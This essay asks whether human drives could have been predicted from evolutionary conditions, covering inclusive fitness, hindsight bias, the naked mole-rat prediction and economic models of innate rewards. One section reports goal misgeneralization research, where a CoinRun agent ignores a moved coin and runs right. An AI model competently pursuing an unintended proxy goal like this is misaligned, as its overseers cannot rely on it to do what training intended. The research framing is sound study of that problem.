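# Could the drives that evolution gave humans have been predicted?

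## Fitness, drives and proxies: the background

People like sweet food, want sex and care about their standing among others. Biologists trace such drives to natural selection, the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more descendants than others in the population. Selection favoured whatever left more copies of genes, but humans ended up wanting many other things, which tended to go along with leaving copies in the conditions where their ancestors lived. Could someone who knew those conditions have predicted these drives? The question belongs mainly to the study of human evolution, but it now also interests researchers who worry about the goals that AI systems acquire in training.

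### Inclusive fitness

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), a founding paper of evolutionary psychology, reduces selection to four ingredients: organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and differences in design cause differences in the rate of reproduction. When all four hold, the design that reproduces faster becomes more common, usually until the whole population has it. The advantage can be tiny. In the simplest model, a gene variant whose carriers leave 101 offspring for every 100 left by others doubles in number relative to the alternative about every 70 generations.

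Genes also spread through the bodies of relatives, who are likely to carry the same variants. Inclusive genetic fitness ("fitness" from here on) takes this into account: it is an organism's effect on how many copies of its genes reach later generations, through its own offspring and its relatives' offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the idea in 1964, together with a rule that Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states in one line:

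selection favours a cooperative act if *br* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost in fitness to the one who acts, *b* the benefit to the one who receives, and *r* how closely the two are related. Hamilton put *r* at one-half for full siblings and one-eighth for cousins. Suppose a woman has one child fewer because she spends years helping her sister, and the sister raises three more children than she otherwise would. Then *br* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the disposition to help. Had she helped a cousin to the same extent, *br* would be 3/8, and selection would work against it. (Siblings have far more than half of their DNA in common, as any two humans do. Relatedness concerns the variants on which people differ.)

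Counting a child twice gives the wrong figure for inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that the sister's three extra children count towards the inclusive fitness of the woman who helped, and that if relatives later help her, the gain counts towards theirs and not hers. They were replying to biologists who want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that also includes the help an individual receives. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, uses a broader formula to try to settle a separate, older argument about how general the rule is. Neither dispute matters much for human drives, since both sides in each agree that selection follows gene copies and differ over how to do the calculation.

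### Why a bird migrates

A trait can have an evolutionary reason without the animal knowing or caring about it. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr gave the classic statement of the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), where he asked why a warbler at his house in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of August 25th. The proximate causes were what happened in the bird, where changes in the season set off an inherited programme of behaviour. The ultimate causes lay in its ancestry, because the ancestors that migrated had reproduced more successfully. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains, Mayr's account doesn't require the warbler to have any goal, including reproduction.

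In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split both kinds of explanation, proximate and evolutionary, in two. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, illustrates the scheme with fever. A full explanation of fever describes the mechanisms that detect infection and raise body temperature, how those mechanisms develop in the individual, what advantage the capacity for fever gave, and how that capacity arose over evolutionary history. These are answers to different questions and do not compete. According to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Mayr's distinction was still widely accepted half a century after his paper, and had had both good and bad effects.

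Predicting a drive requires reasoning from an evolutionary explanation to a proximate one. The first does not determine the second, because many mechanisms could meet the same need. For example, inbreeding lowers fitness in long-lived mammals, so one can predict that selection would favour some way of avoiding sex with close kin, but not which cue the mechanism will use. For humans, Tooby and Cosmides point to a mechanism named after the anthropologist Edward Westermarck, in which children who spend their first years in close company later lose sexual interest in each other. An observer could as easily have guessed that the cue was smell or facial resemblance.

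### Carrying out adaptations

In the 1980s some biologists and anthropologists treated humans and other animals as if each individual were trying to maximize its fitness. One of them, Austin Hughes, held that a biological explanation of a widespread behaviour has to show what the behaviour does for fitness today. Tooby and Cosmides rejected this, as the anthropologist Donald Symons had shortly before. They argued that past selection built the designs organisms now have, and present conditions could not have influenced it, so a behaviour's present usefulness cannot explain why the behaviour exists. If the behaviour is still useful, that is because present conditions still resemble past ones in the respects that matter to the mechanism behind it. They thought people confused two kinds of feedback process. Selection tends to raise fitness, and processes in the mind pursue goals, but it does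 not follow that minds pursue fitness. In their view, an organism carries out its inherited adaptations, which are designs that spread because they solved recurring problems for its ancestors.

They support the claim with a long list of things people do that add nothing to their fitness, including taking drugs, voting, giving blood, hiking and doing evolutionary biology. They also mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged more than ten healthy children. If people were trying to maximise their fitness, one would expect the Hutterites' neighbours to take an interest in how they raised so many children, but hardly anyone did.

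An obvious objection is that humans have reproduced very successfully, growing from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years. Tooby and Cosmides accept the figure but argue that better food production and medicine account for most or all of the growth, and that gains that large would hide the failure of almost every other mechanism. Their reply holds only up to a point, because although a population total cannot show that a particular drive still serves fitness, it also cannot show that the drive has stopped doing so.

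The best-known wording of the claim also comes from Tooby and Cosmides, in a 1992 chapter: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought it to a wider public in 2007 with two essays, now on the site Read the Sequences. His example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* is the taste bud, a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuits. It works as it did fifty thousand years ago, although for many people calories have gone from scarce to harmful. He compares it to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended.

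The other essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, is about how one criterion produced many wants. Selection favoured only fitness, yet no human had an explicit concept of fitness before the twentieth century. Brains came to contain many separate rewards for things that had once gone along with reproduction, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". His examples include sugar and fat, love of one's children, status, sex, song, play and learning for its own sake. The essay is popular writing and offers no new evidence. Yudkowsky also compiled his examples already knowing what humans desire, so the list cannot show whether those desires were foreseeable.

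### Drives, proxies and what can happen to them

A *drive*, such as hunger, is an inherited disposition to find some things rewarding or aversive. A *learned want* is a specific desire that a person acquires through experience, guided by drives. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution supplied the author's hunger, but he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. His wish for that cheese is a learned want. The distinction matters because hunger is much easier to predict than a desire for Swiss cheese or ice cream.

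A *proxy* is something that a creature or system pursues for its own sake and that was correlated with what it was selected or trained for. Sexual pleasure is a proxy for fitness because people seek it for itself, and in the past seeking it tended to produce children. Something can be both the object of a drive and a proxy, since "proxy" describes its relation to what was selected or trained for.

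*Mismatch* occurs when a drive produces a different result because conditions have changed since selection shaped it. One example is the Westermarck mechanism, which reduces sexual interest in the people one grew up with. Among human ancestors, those people were mostly kin, so the mechanism prevented incest. On Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy, the children later showed little sexual interest in one another, so the mechanism ruled out suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides call the mechanism only "putatively" common to the species, but if they are right about it, it worked the same way on the kibbutz as it had among human ancestors.

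A *by-product* is a trait that selection did not favour for itself but that comes along with traits it did favour. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, not because selection favoured the colour. Tooby and Cosmides point out that biologists can usually identify by-products only as what remains after they have described the adaptations, and that one could name endlessly many by-products because an organism can be described in endlessly many ways. Both points make it hard to list by-products beforehand.

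### The ancestral environment

All of these definitions depend on past conditions. Tooby and Cosmides define the *ancestral environment* of a trait statistically, as a composite of all the conditions that affected the trait while selection was shaping it, with each condition weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it changed their fitness. A rare famine that killed half a band may therefore count for more than years of ordinary weather. Critics took them to mean something like a particular place and time, such as an African savanna in the Stone Age, and complained that this made the past a "featureless monolith". But the composite can include variation. One of their examples is a rule by which kangaroo rats run a 17.6% higher risk from predatory birds under a cloudless full moon, in a certain season, if they range as adult males do.

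Each trait has its own composite of ancestral conditions, and those that shaped the human eye reach back much further than those that shaped language. Tooby and Cosmides use "Pleistocene" for the human ancestral environment as a whole, as shorthand for the period in which most human adaptations took their present form. They allow exceptions, such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk. They estimate that, for a complex adaptation, the last 50,000 generations matter a hundred times as much as the last 500.

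Nobody can observe the past directly, so Tooby and Cosmides recommend existing adaptations as the most reliable record of it: eyes show that there was light, and male sexual jealousy shows that there was infidelity. They answer the charge of circularity by pointing to the hundreds of adaptations that constrain one another and to comparisons with other species. That may be good enough for reconstructing the past, but it is a problem for prediction, because an observer who inferred past infidelity from jealousy can hardly claim to have predicted the jealousy.

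### The agent that ran past the coin

Machine learning has its own version of the gap between what a process selects for and what it produces. In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training signal was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from cases where the designers rewarded the wrong thing. The usual example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles,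 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had brought exactly the same reward during training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. An agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would have behaved the same way, so that was another possible proxy, and it took further experiments to favour "move right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%.

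AI researchers took up the human case because it looks like the same thing on a larger scale. Evolution favoured fitness, but it produced capable creatures that care about food and love instead. Langosco and colleagues draw this comparison, and they warn that if complex tasks are full of proxies, it may be very hard to predict which objectives a trained system will have.

Could an observer who knew the ancestral environment have listed human drives in advance, and in how much detail? What do later surprises, such as contraception, ornament and art, show about such lists, including lists of the proxies an AI system might pick up in training?

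## What would count as predicting a drive

Suppose an observer knew the ancestral environment but had never met a human. If she predicted that humans would like sweet things, she would be correctly predicting a drive. If she predicted that they would want ice cream, that would be a learned want. If she predicted that factories would make ice cream by the tonne, that would be the behaviour of a society, which depends on refrigeration, prices, advertising and law as well as on what people like. Someone who thinks human desires were unforeseeable and someone who thinks they were obvious can both be right, because the first can point to ice cream and the second to sweetness.

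Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A grocer with ten years of sales figures can forecast next summer's ice cream sales without knowing anything about taste. Knowing how much people like sugar is not enough to predict how much they will eat, because wartime rationing can reduce consumption without changing how much they like it.

### Detail, information and timing

Each detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to be true. Suppose the observer is 95% sure that humans will like energy-rich food. Given that, she thinks it 70% likely that a sweet taste will be one of the cues, and given both, she sees a 5% chance that frozen, sweetened cream will become a favourite. The probability she gives to all three is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.05, or about 3%. If the last prediction turned out false, she would learn little about whether the other two were true. Aliens who predicted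 that humans would crave bear fat would be wrong about the favourite dish but right about energy-rich food.

What can be predicted also depends on what the observer is allowed to know. The aye-aye, a kind of lemur, and the woodpecker both eat grubs that they dig out of dead wood. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that they do this with different anatomy, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. An observer who knew only about the grubs could predict an animal that digs for them, but she would need to know its ancestry to predict what it digs with. Similarly, she might infer from the environment that humans need energy, but she would need to know their ancestry and physiology to predict which tastes their tongues can detect. To predict ice cream, she would also need to know about technology that came much later.

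She must not use any knowledge of what humans are like today. This also rules out descriptions of the ancestral environment that researchers inferred from human traits.

Finally, the prediction has to come before the predictor knows the result, though the thing predicted may already exist. *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (Braude, 1997) gives the example of Neptune. In 1845 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from its effect on the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found it the next year. Nobody predicts human drives without already knowing the result, because everyone who tries is human.

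### Knowing how it turned out

Knowing a result changes how likely it seems to have been, an effect that psychologists call hindsight bias. Research on it began with experiments from 1975, later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Each group was given a different outcome, so only one was told the truth.

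Students who had heard no outcome put the chance of a British victory, the actual outcome, at 33.8%. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%, and this difference was the largest in the experiment. False reports had the same effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had heard no outcome. Across all four events, students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

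The students also rated how much each fact in the account mattered. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 on a seven-point scale among students who thought the British had won, and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. Knowing the outcome can easily have a similar effect on judgments about the ancestral environment. The presence of ripe fruit looks like one of the most important facts about that environment to someone who knows that people love sugar, but it would be one among thousands to someone who didn't.

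Fischhoff considered whether the students were simply, and reasonably, learning from the outcome. He therefore asked a second group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but being told an outcome still raised the chance they gave it by 9.2 points. When a third group guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, the increase was 8.7 points. In another study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to the events they believed had taken place.

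FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 result and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues tested 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The size of the effect in this set-up is therefore uncertain, but the wider evidence for the bias is stronger. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites it in many laboratory and practical settings, including clinical diagnosis and court judgments. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier view might.

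Promising to allow for hindsight when "predicting" sexual desire or status seeking therefore does little. It would be better to predict the drives of a species whose habits the predictor doesn't know, or at least to count failed predictions along with successful ones.

### Scoring a list

For a list of predicted drives, a *hit* is a listed drive that humans have, a *miss* is a human drive that the list leaves out, and a *false alarm* is a listed drive that humans lack.

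Suppose, for simplicity, that humans had exactly six drives: a taste for sweet things, aversion to pain, sexual desire, love of one's children, concern for standing and pleasure in music (though whether music belongs on the list is disputed). One observer predicts five: sweetness, pain, sex, love of children and a wish for as many descendants as possible. People's indifference to how the Hutterites raised so many children suggests that the last is a false alarm. A second observer lists everything that might have helped an ancestor, sixty drives in all, including the six that humans have.

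| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 5 | 60 |
| Hits | 4 | 6 |
| Misses | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1 | 54 |
| Share of real drives found | 67% | 100% |
| Share of entries that are right | 80% | 10% |

The short list is much better evidence that its writer knew something, although it left out standing and music, because its success is harder to match by chance. Suppose there were 100 plausible candidates. Someone picking 60 of them at random would include all six drives about once in 24 tries. Someone picking five at random would get four or more right about once in 53,000 tries. Counting only how many drives a list includes would favor the long list, and a long enough list would include every drive even if its writer knew nothing.

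A list can also score well by being vague. The single entry "things that helped ancestors survive and reproduce" covers most of the six drives with no false alarms, but it doesn't tell anyone what humans will enjoy. The level of detail has to be set before scoring starts, or the writer of the list can switch to a vaguer reading whenever a specific one fails. How much false alarms matter depends on what the list is for, and someone who can check each entry easily may accept fifty-four of them.

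### The naked mole-rat

Biologists have made at least one striking prediction of this kind in advance, although it was about a social system rather than a drive. In colonies of ants and termites, a queen breeds and sterile workers help to raise her young, an arrangement called eusociality. In the early 1970s nobody knew of a eusocial vertebrate. Hamilton had suggested that ants, bees and wasps became eusocial so often because their males have only one set of chromosomes, so full sisters are more closely related to each other (*r* is three-quarters) than a mother is to her own offspring (one-half).

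Richard Alexander, an entomologist at the University of Michigan, thought other factors mattered more. *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat* (Gadagkar, 2021) summarizes Alexander's 1974 argument that eusociality evolves more easily where parents and offspring live close together in protected nests and parents can manipulate their offspring into becoming sterile workers. Critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents too, so some of them ought to be eusocial. According to Braude, Alexander responded by working out what such an animal would be like.

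He started from primitive termites, which nest inside logs. The nest had to be safe, because a large colony is a rich meal for a predator. It also had to be expandable, and in or near plentiful food that the animals could collect at little risk. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, which suggested a mammal, and specifically a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, since the small roots and grubs that moles eat are too scattered to feed a group. Plants tend to grow big tubers where they must survive a dry season, which suggested a part of the tropics with wet and dry seasons. The soil would be hard clay, to keep out digging predators. The main predator would be something like a snake, able to get into the burrow but vulnerable to one or a few brave defenders. Together these features suggested the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

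Alexander described this imaginary animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At Northern Arizona University, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent of East Africa, and suggested he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied its ecology and physiology. Nobody yet knew how its colonies worked. Later research, including a paper Jarvis published in 1981, confirmed that the colonies have a breeding queen and non-breeding workers.

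Zoologists therefore already knew the animal, but Alexander correctly predicted its social system. His prediction is still impressive, and much more detailed than "some mammal will turn out to be eusocial". He based it partly on the environment, but he also reasoned from termites, which had already evolved the social system he was trying to predict, and from what he knew about rodents.

The record also has weaknesses. Braude wrote his account about twenty years after the lectures, to rebut the claim that evolutionary biology cannot predict anything, and he cites no written record of them. He had taken his doctorate on naked mole-rats at Alexander's university. The Nixon study gives reason to doubt recollections of successful forecasts, although the outline of the story doesn't depend on anyone's memory of exact probabilities. Braude also doesn't say how many other animals fitted the description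 but turned out to live alone or in pairs, so we don't know how many false predictions the description would have produced.

None of the twelve features is a drive. The closest is the defenders' readiness to face a snake, but a naturalist could not tell from the description whether a smell, a sound or the sight of the snake triggers it.

### Stories that always fit

Gould and Lewontin made the classic case against this kind of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), which attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the dome rests on rounded arches with tapering triangular spaces between them. Putting a dome on such arches always creates these spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists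 regularly made the same mistake, by taking a by-product for something that selection had favoured.

Their more serious complaint was that this kind of explanation could not be proved wrong. When one story about what a trait was for fails, its supporters look for another of the same sort, and they often accept a story merely because it is consistent with natural selection.

Gould and Lewontin give the example of a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash, who put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, and did so less each time after that. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while there is still paternity to lose. But the males might have recognized the model, and Barash could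 have tested that by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, they found no attacks on mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in their species, so that both results made evolutionary sense, and Gould and Lewontin ask in response "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

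The charge seriously weakens most after-the-fact accounts of human drives. One way to test an account is to try explaining the opposite result. If humans found sweetness disgusting, someone could explain that sweet fruit is often overripe and that fermenting fruit makes an animal slow and careless. If that explanation is as easy to come up with as the usual one for why we like sugar, then the usual one is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the liking.

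The charge applies to Alexander's prediction too, but less strongly. Once Vaughan had named a species, the prediction would have failed if Jarvis had found ordinary breeding pairs in the burrows. Before that, it was unlikely to fail, because Alexander could have said that suitable conditions allow such a mammal to evolve but don't guarantee it.

Gould and Lewontin criticized a habit of argument, which a biologist can avoid by saying beforehand what result would count against an explanation. Whether evolution is regular enough for such predictions to succeed is a separate question, which biologists have been able to test since 1979.

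### Running evolution again

Gould later asked what would happen if we could replay "life's tape" from an earlier point. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again and regretted that no one could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, and Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies.

The longest-running experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski's group started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell's descendants and kept them on limited glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve had evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes had changed across populations, but rarely by the same mutation. The results of the other laboratory studies are broadly similar. Populations in the same conditions tend to end up about equally fit, but they differ more in their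 traits and still more in their genes.

There was one large exception. The medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations one population began to grow on it, and none of the other eleven ever has. Blount restarted that population from frozen samples taken at sixteen points in its history. The ability evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation must have made this more likely. An observer who knew everything in the medium and predicted faster growth on glucose would have been right about all twelve populations, but a prediction that they would evolve to eat citrate would have been right about only one.

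Some newer work finds more repetition, even in the genes. The populations in *Beyond Fixation* came from similar founders and already carried plenty of genetic variation, so they could draw on the same existing variants, whereas Lenski's had to wait for new mutations. Those under the same selection reached highly reproducible genetic states, which *Beyond Fixation* interprets as strong evidence against a dominant role for historical chance. *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate* reports that repeatability varies between groups of organisms, populations and genes, and is lower in experiments where a trait's genetic basis is more complex. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes that live in extreme conditions, accepts that evolution can repeat itself and treats whether anyone can predict when it will as the open question.

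Researchers have also followed wild populations as they evolve, which avoids a problem with inferring past selection from its results. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* warns that selection that changes direction quickly can look like no change at all to someone who sees only the end result. Anyone who infers ancestral conditions from living humans faces this problem.

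Humans evolved only once, and none of these experiments measured a drive. If the pattern carries over to human drives, an observer should be able to predict well that humans would seek energy and avoid injury, less well which cues the mechanism would use, and badly which opportunities they would exploit when those depend on a lucky sequence of mutations.

### Ev and her humans

In a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, the observer chooses the drives instead of having to guess them. He imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them brains that learn during their lifetimes, then adds drives to steer the learning. To keep them from getting hurt, she adds sensors for injury and makes pain aversive. To get them to eat sugary food, she puts a detector on the tongue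 and makes its signal rewarding, more so when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

Modern people would surprise Ev. Some care intensely about walking under ladders, the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. People eat ice cream and drink cola, and they play video games indoors to satisfy an urge to explore that she meant for the surrounding country. Even though her notes would list every drive and include no false ones, she could not have predicted these wants from them.

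The story is Byrnes's judgement about what would surprise a designer, and he concedes that people today can say, with hindsight, that Ev should have seen it all coming. In some cases she could have. People come to want ice cream in a simple way. They eat some, the drive makes it rewarding, and they want more. Ev could have predicted this if someone had told her about sugar refineries and freezers. She could also have predicted the desire for video games if she had known about the later technology.

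Ladders and Jupiter are different, because no new machine explains them. Ev might have expected that creatures who look for causes and copy one another would pick up some groundless fears, and that people who care about status would compete over fashions. But her design doesn't determine which fears or fashions they end up with, so two societies of her humans could have the same drives and differ on both.

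The appetite drugs would have been hard to foresee for another reason. People take them to reduce their own hunger because they want to be thinner or healthier. Ev could have predicted that her humans' drives would sometimes conflict, since she gave them several. To predict Ozempic, she would also have had to foresee that humans would one day understand their hunger well enough to reduce it.

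## Why selection rewards intermediate goals

Ev gave her humans several drives, including a reward for sugar and an aversion to injury. An observer who knew only that selection favours fitness might well have expected a single drive instead, a desire for as many descendants as possible, which would leave people to work out that they have to eat. That desire was the short list's one false alarm in the invented scoring example.

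Economists have worked on the puzzle since the 1990s. They describe what someone wants with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she wants more. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that a rational creature that cared only about offspring would value food only as a means to having them, but people like food for itself. People also have fewer children than they could in order to consume more of other things. In the demographic transition, for example, birth rates fell even as incomes rose.

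### What selection supplies and what the individual supplies

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager, an idea he takes from the game theorist Ken Binmore. The owner can't see everything that happens from day to day, so she offers the manager a contract that rewards good results and leaves the daily decisions to him. When economists write that selection "knows" food is good, they mean that, generation after generation, people who enjoyed eating left more descendants than people who didn't.

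Selection cannot supply knowledge of where food is today, because herds move and trees stop fruiting much faster than gene variants spread. An individual can see these changes for herself. An inherited pleasure in eating makes her look for food even if she has no idea how food affects her fertility, and she uses what she sees and remembers to decide where to look.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work this out for a forager who chooses which foods to look for, how to divide her time between them and where to go for each. Each food has some chance of turning up at each place, and how fast she has children depends on how much of each food she gets. If those chances had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed her whole routine, including the hours she spends at the river. More plausibly, they change too quickly for that. It is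 then best for her to inherit a way of valuing each combination of foods by its effect on her rate of having children, and to find the best places herself. If the river dries up, she can go elsewhere without any change in her genes. Her inherited values also lead her to eat a balanced diet, whose benefits she could hardly discover from her own experience.

Rayo and Robson consider two other ways people might have evolved and reject both as unrealistic. In the first, people are born knowing everything that selection responds to, so a wish for offspring is enough. But nobody is born knowing that a child's health depends partly on how well its parents' immune systems match. In the second, rewards depend on every detail of a person's circumstances, so selection can reward exactly the right act in each situation and people never need to think. Rewards do vary somewhat with circumstances, since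 a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day, but they can't cover every case. The remaining possibility is fixed rewards and a person who reasons about how to get them. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, she will choose as well as if she had both the information that selection responds to and her own information about her circumstances.

A small example shows how. Suppose a family must decide how many baskets of food to store for the winter, and that they lose offspring in proportion to the square of the distance from the right number. Ancestral experience points to ten baskets. The family's own observations point to six, but they are only a third as precise. The best estimate from both is (3 × 10 + 6) / 4, or nine. A family that cared only about offspring, and had only its own observations, would store six. If *x* is the number of baskets, the following utility function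 leads them to store nine:

utility = offspring − 3(*x* − 10)².

The extra term makes them uneasy when their store is far from ten baskets, whether or not they know why. Its weight, 3, is the precision of the ancestral information divided by the precision of their own observations. If their observations were perfect, the weight would be zero and they would not need this feeling.

Rayo and Robson use the example of a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many of them. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong built-in fear does little harm. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and looking at the water is a better guide than any inherited rule.

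### A reward that corrects mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from the fact that people reason imperfectly. In their model, a person makes a single choice to accept or reject an option, such as eating a certain food. Her chance of success, which can mean surviving long enough to reproduce, is *p* if she accepts and *q* if she rejects. She doesn't know either number, but she gets a signal about each. She turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.

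Selection can set how much she values the outcomes and the act. Success is worth 1 to her and failure 0, and accepting has a value *y* of its own, whatever happens afterwards. If *y* is zero, she eats only because she thinks that eating will help her survive and reproduce. If *y* is positive, she also enjoys it. Let *d* be her estimate of *p* − *q*. She accepts whenever

*y* + *d* > 0.

If she judges the chances correctly, the best value of *y* is zero, and a wish for successful reproduction does strictly better than a set of appetites. If she misjudges them, the best *y* makes her undecided exactly when the two choices really are equally good on average.

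One of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples can be told as a story about a forager in a drought, who can go out for food or stay at home. Her chance of success if she goes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she judges it exactly. Her chance if she stays is always one-third, but her estimate of it is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she doesn't enjoy food, she goes whenever going seems more likely to succeed than staying, and she succeeds half the time. She stays at home too often, because on average she thinks staying is safer than it is. The best correction is a pleasure in food worth one-third as much to her as success. It raises her success rate to about 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for someone who knew both chances. People with the pleasure would succeed about 5% more often than people without it, so their numbers relative to the others would double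 roughly every 14 generations.

Selection can easily make people like carrots a little more or a little less, and the variants that do best will spread however complicated the effects of carrots are. It would be far harder to build a brain that was born knowing about vitamin A and all its effects on health. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of sex, where a random encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time and the chance varies with the partners' age and health. Selection can easily strengthen the desire for sex, but it would be very hard for it to build in knowledge of these odds.

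There is also some evidence that knowledge without feeling does not lead people to act. Robson describes a 1997 experiment in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but had occasional losses so large that drawing from them lost money overall. Healthy people began to avoid these decks before they could explain why, and their skin reacted as if to a threat. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain had no such reaction, and they kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad. The experiment suggests that feelings are necessary for good choices, at least of this kind, though it can't show why selection produced them.

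### Close decisions

A reward changes a person's choice only when she is nearly undecided. A starving person will eat whether or not the food is tasty, so selection can't improve her choice by making the food tastier. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that a drive's strength depends on the mistakes people would make in close decisions without it, not on how much its object matters for fitness.

People who generally overestimate the value of an option may therefore still need a push towards it, if they underestimate it when they are undecided. A very valuable option can need no reward if people understand its value. If people want sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't need a separate pleasure in courtship. But the urge to blink becomes irresistible within seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not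 blinking is a good idea.

They use the same reasoning to explain temptation. Suppose that hunting conditions changed often and people could learn about them, whereas the risk of famine was stable and hard to judge. A hunter who thought a trip too dangerous was then probably right, but someone who thought food so plentiful that he could leave a steak uneaten was quite likely wrong. Making steak more enjoyable everywhere would send people on too many dangerous hunts. It would be better to make it unpleasant to leave a steak that is already there, because this would encourage people to eat it without encouraging them to hunt. They think this is why cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. An observer who predicted that humans would like energy-rich food would have been right but would have missed the effect of having it within reach. She could perhaps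 have worked this out from the model if she had known which things ancestral people judged well.

### Few children and many meals

Robson gives a simpler reason why people can't learn what is good for them by counting their offspring, which is that they have too few. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A gives one child with probability one-third and two children with probability two-thirds, and option B has the probabilities reversed. Someone who doesn't know these odds tries each option once, then keeps the one that gave more children, or tosses a coin if they tied. She ends up with B one time in three. On average, she then has about 1.56 children per try, compared with 1.67 for someone born preferring A. At that rate, people with the inborn preference would double in number relative to experimenters about every ten generations.

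Real differences between foods are probably much smaller. Suppose that women who eat a certain food raise 4.4 children on average, that women who don't eat it raise 4.0, and that the number varies from woman to woman with a variance of 4. These figures are only an assumption, but they make it possible to work out how many lifetimes someone would need to compare in order to notice the difference. Scientists often want at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of women needed in each group is then

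2 × 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² ≈ 392,

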